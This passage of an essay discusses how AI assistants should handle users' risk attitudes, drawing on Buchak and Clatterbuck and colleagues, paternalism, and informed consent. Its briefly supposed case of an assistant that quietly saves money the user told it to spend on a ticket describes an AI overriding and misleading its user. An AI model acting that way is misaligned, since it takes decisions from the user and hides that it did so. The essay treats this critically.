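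Developers also need a default for users whose attitudes to risk they don't know. Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude within reason unless we know that the person's own attitude is different. Her example is a driver who finds that the seat belts in the back of his car are broken. He needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but he can stop to fix the belts without asking, even if that makes him late.

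Clatterbuck and colleagues object that the rule counts exposing people to losses as a harm but overlooks the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose adviser kept her money in cash for 40 years could reasonably complain. Clatterbuck and colleagues think the rule already assumes the caution it is supposed to justify. One could reply that people often find losses harder to recover from than missed gains, which is plausible for injuries and life savings but not for small sums.

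Under both the cautious default and plain averaging, the assistant should take the 40 dollars over the lottery ticket. The two rules give different answers when the choice is between a coin flip for 1,000 dollars and a sure 400. With r(p) = p², a cautious assistant values the flip at 250 dollars and takes the 400, while one that uses plain averaging values it at 500 and takes the flip. A developer who rejects perceived probabilities still has to choose between these two rules.

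### Consent and information

On the account of paternalism that Clatterbuck and colleagues use, a person acts paternalistically if he interferes with someone's autonomy, without her consent, because he thinks it will benefit her. An assistant that uses the true 1% doesn't interfere with a user's autonomy if she has asked it to manage her money well, but it does if she has told it to buy the ticket and it quietly saves the 40 dollars instead.

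*Positive Alignment* (2026), which discusses AI systems meant to help people flourish, asks when such a system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of her long-term good, and who has the standing to define that good. It leaves both questions open and says they have no purely technical answer. The danger of overriding people is clearest when the developer gains from it, because a company that could overrule its users whenever it judged them biased would then have a strong incentive to find biases.

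In most cases, an assistant can avoid the problem by telling the user what she may have missed. In the ticket example, it can tell her that the chance of winning is 1%, that the average payout is 10 dollars, and that it will buy the ticket if she still wants it. This corrects her belief that the chance is 2% and leaves the decision weight up to her. It takes her a few seconds, and if she buys the ticket anyway, the assistant has at least not pretended that she agreed with it.

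This approach has limits in Happyville, where residents have already heard the facts many times. Trust may matter more than clarity there. Residents who distrust officials might believe tests they commissioned themselves. Similarly, users who suspect that an AI company wants to save money or avoid lawsuits might want a source other than the company's assistant.

Asking for approval can also become a formality. Approval counts as consent only if the user has the time and information to refuse. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for the driver to do anything useful, yet prosecutors charged the driver and not the company. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to reduce their legal liability in the same way, by having users approve an agent's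 plans at the last moment.

An agent that makes thousands of small decisions can't ask about each one, so it needs standing instructions. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that after a bad result, the agent could tell the user how likely that result had been and ask whether she wants it to keep making such decisions. This is more informative than asking her to rate the outcome, because it reminds her that a good decision can turn out badly. The agent should also ask after some lucky wins, so that she doesn't learn only from losses.

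The developer still has to decide how to ask the question. A person with the 1992 weights says yes to each of the hundred tickets separately but no to all of them as a package. Both questions are honest, and she gives real consent in both cases, but the developer's choice of question decides whether she buys the tickets. An assistant could show her both questions and let her choose which answer it should follow.
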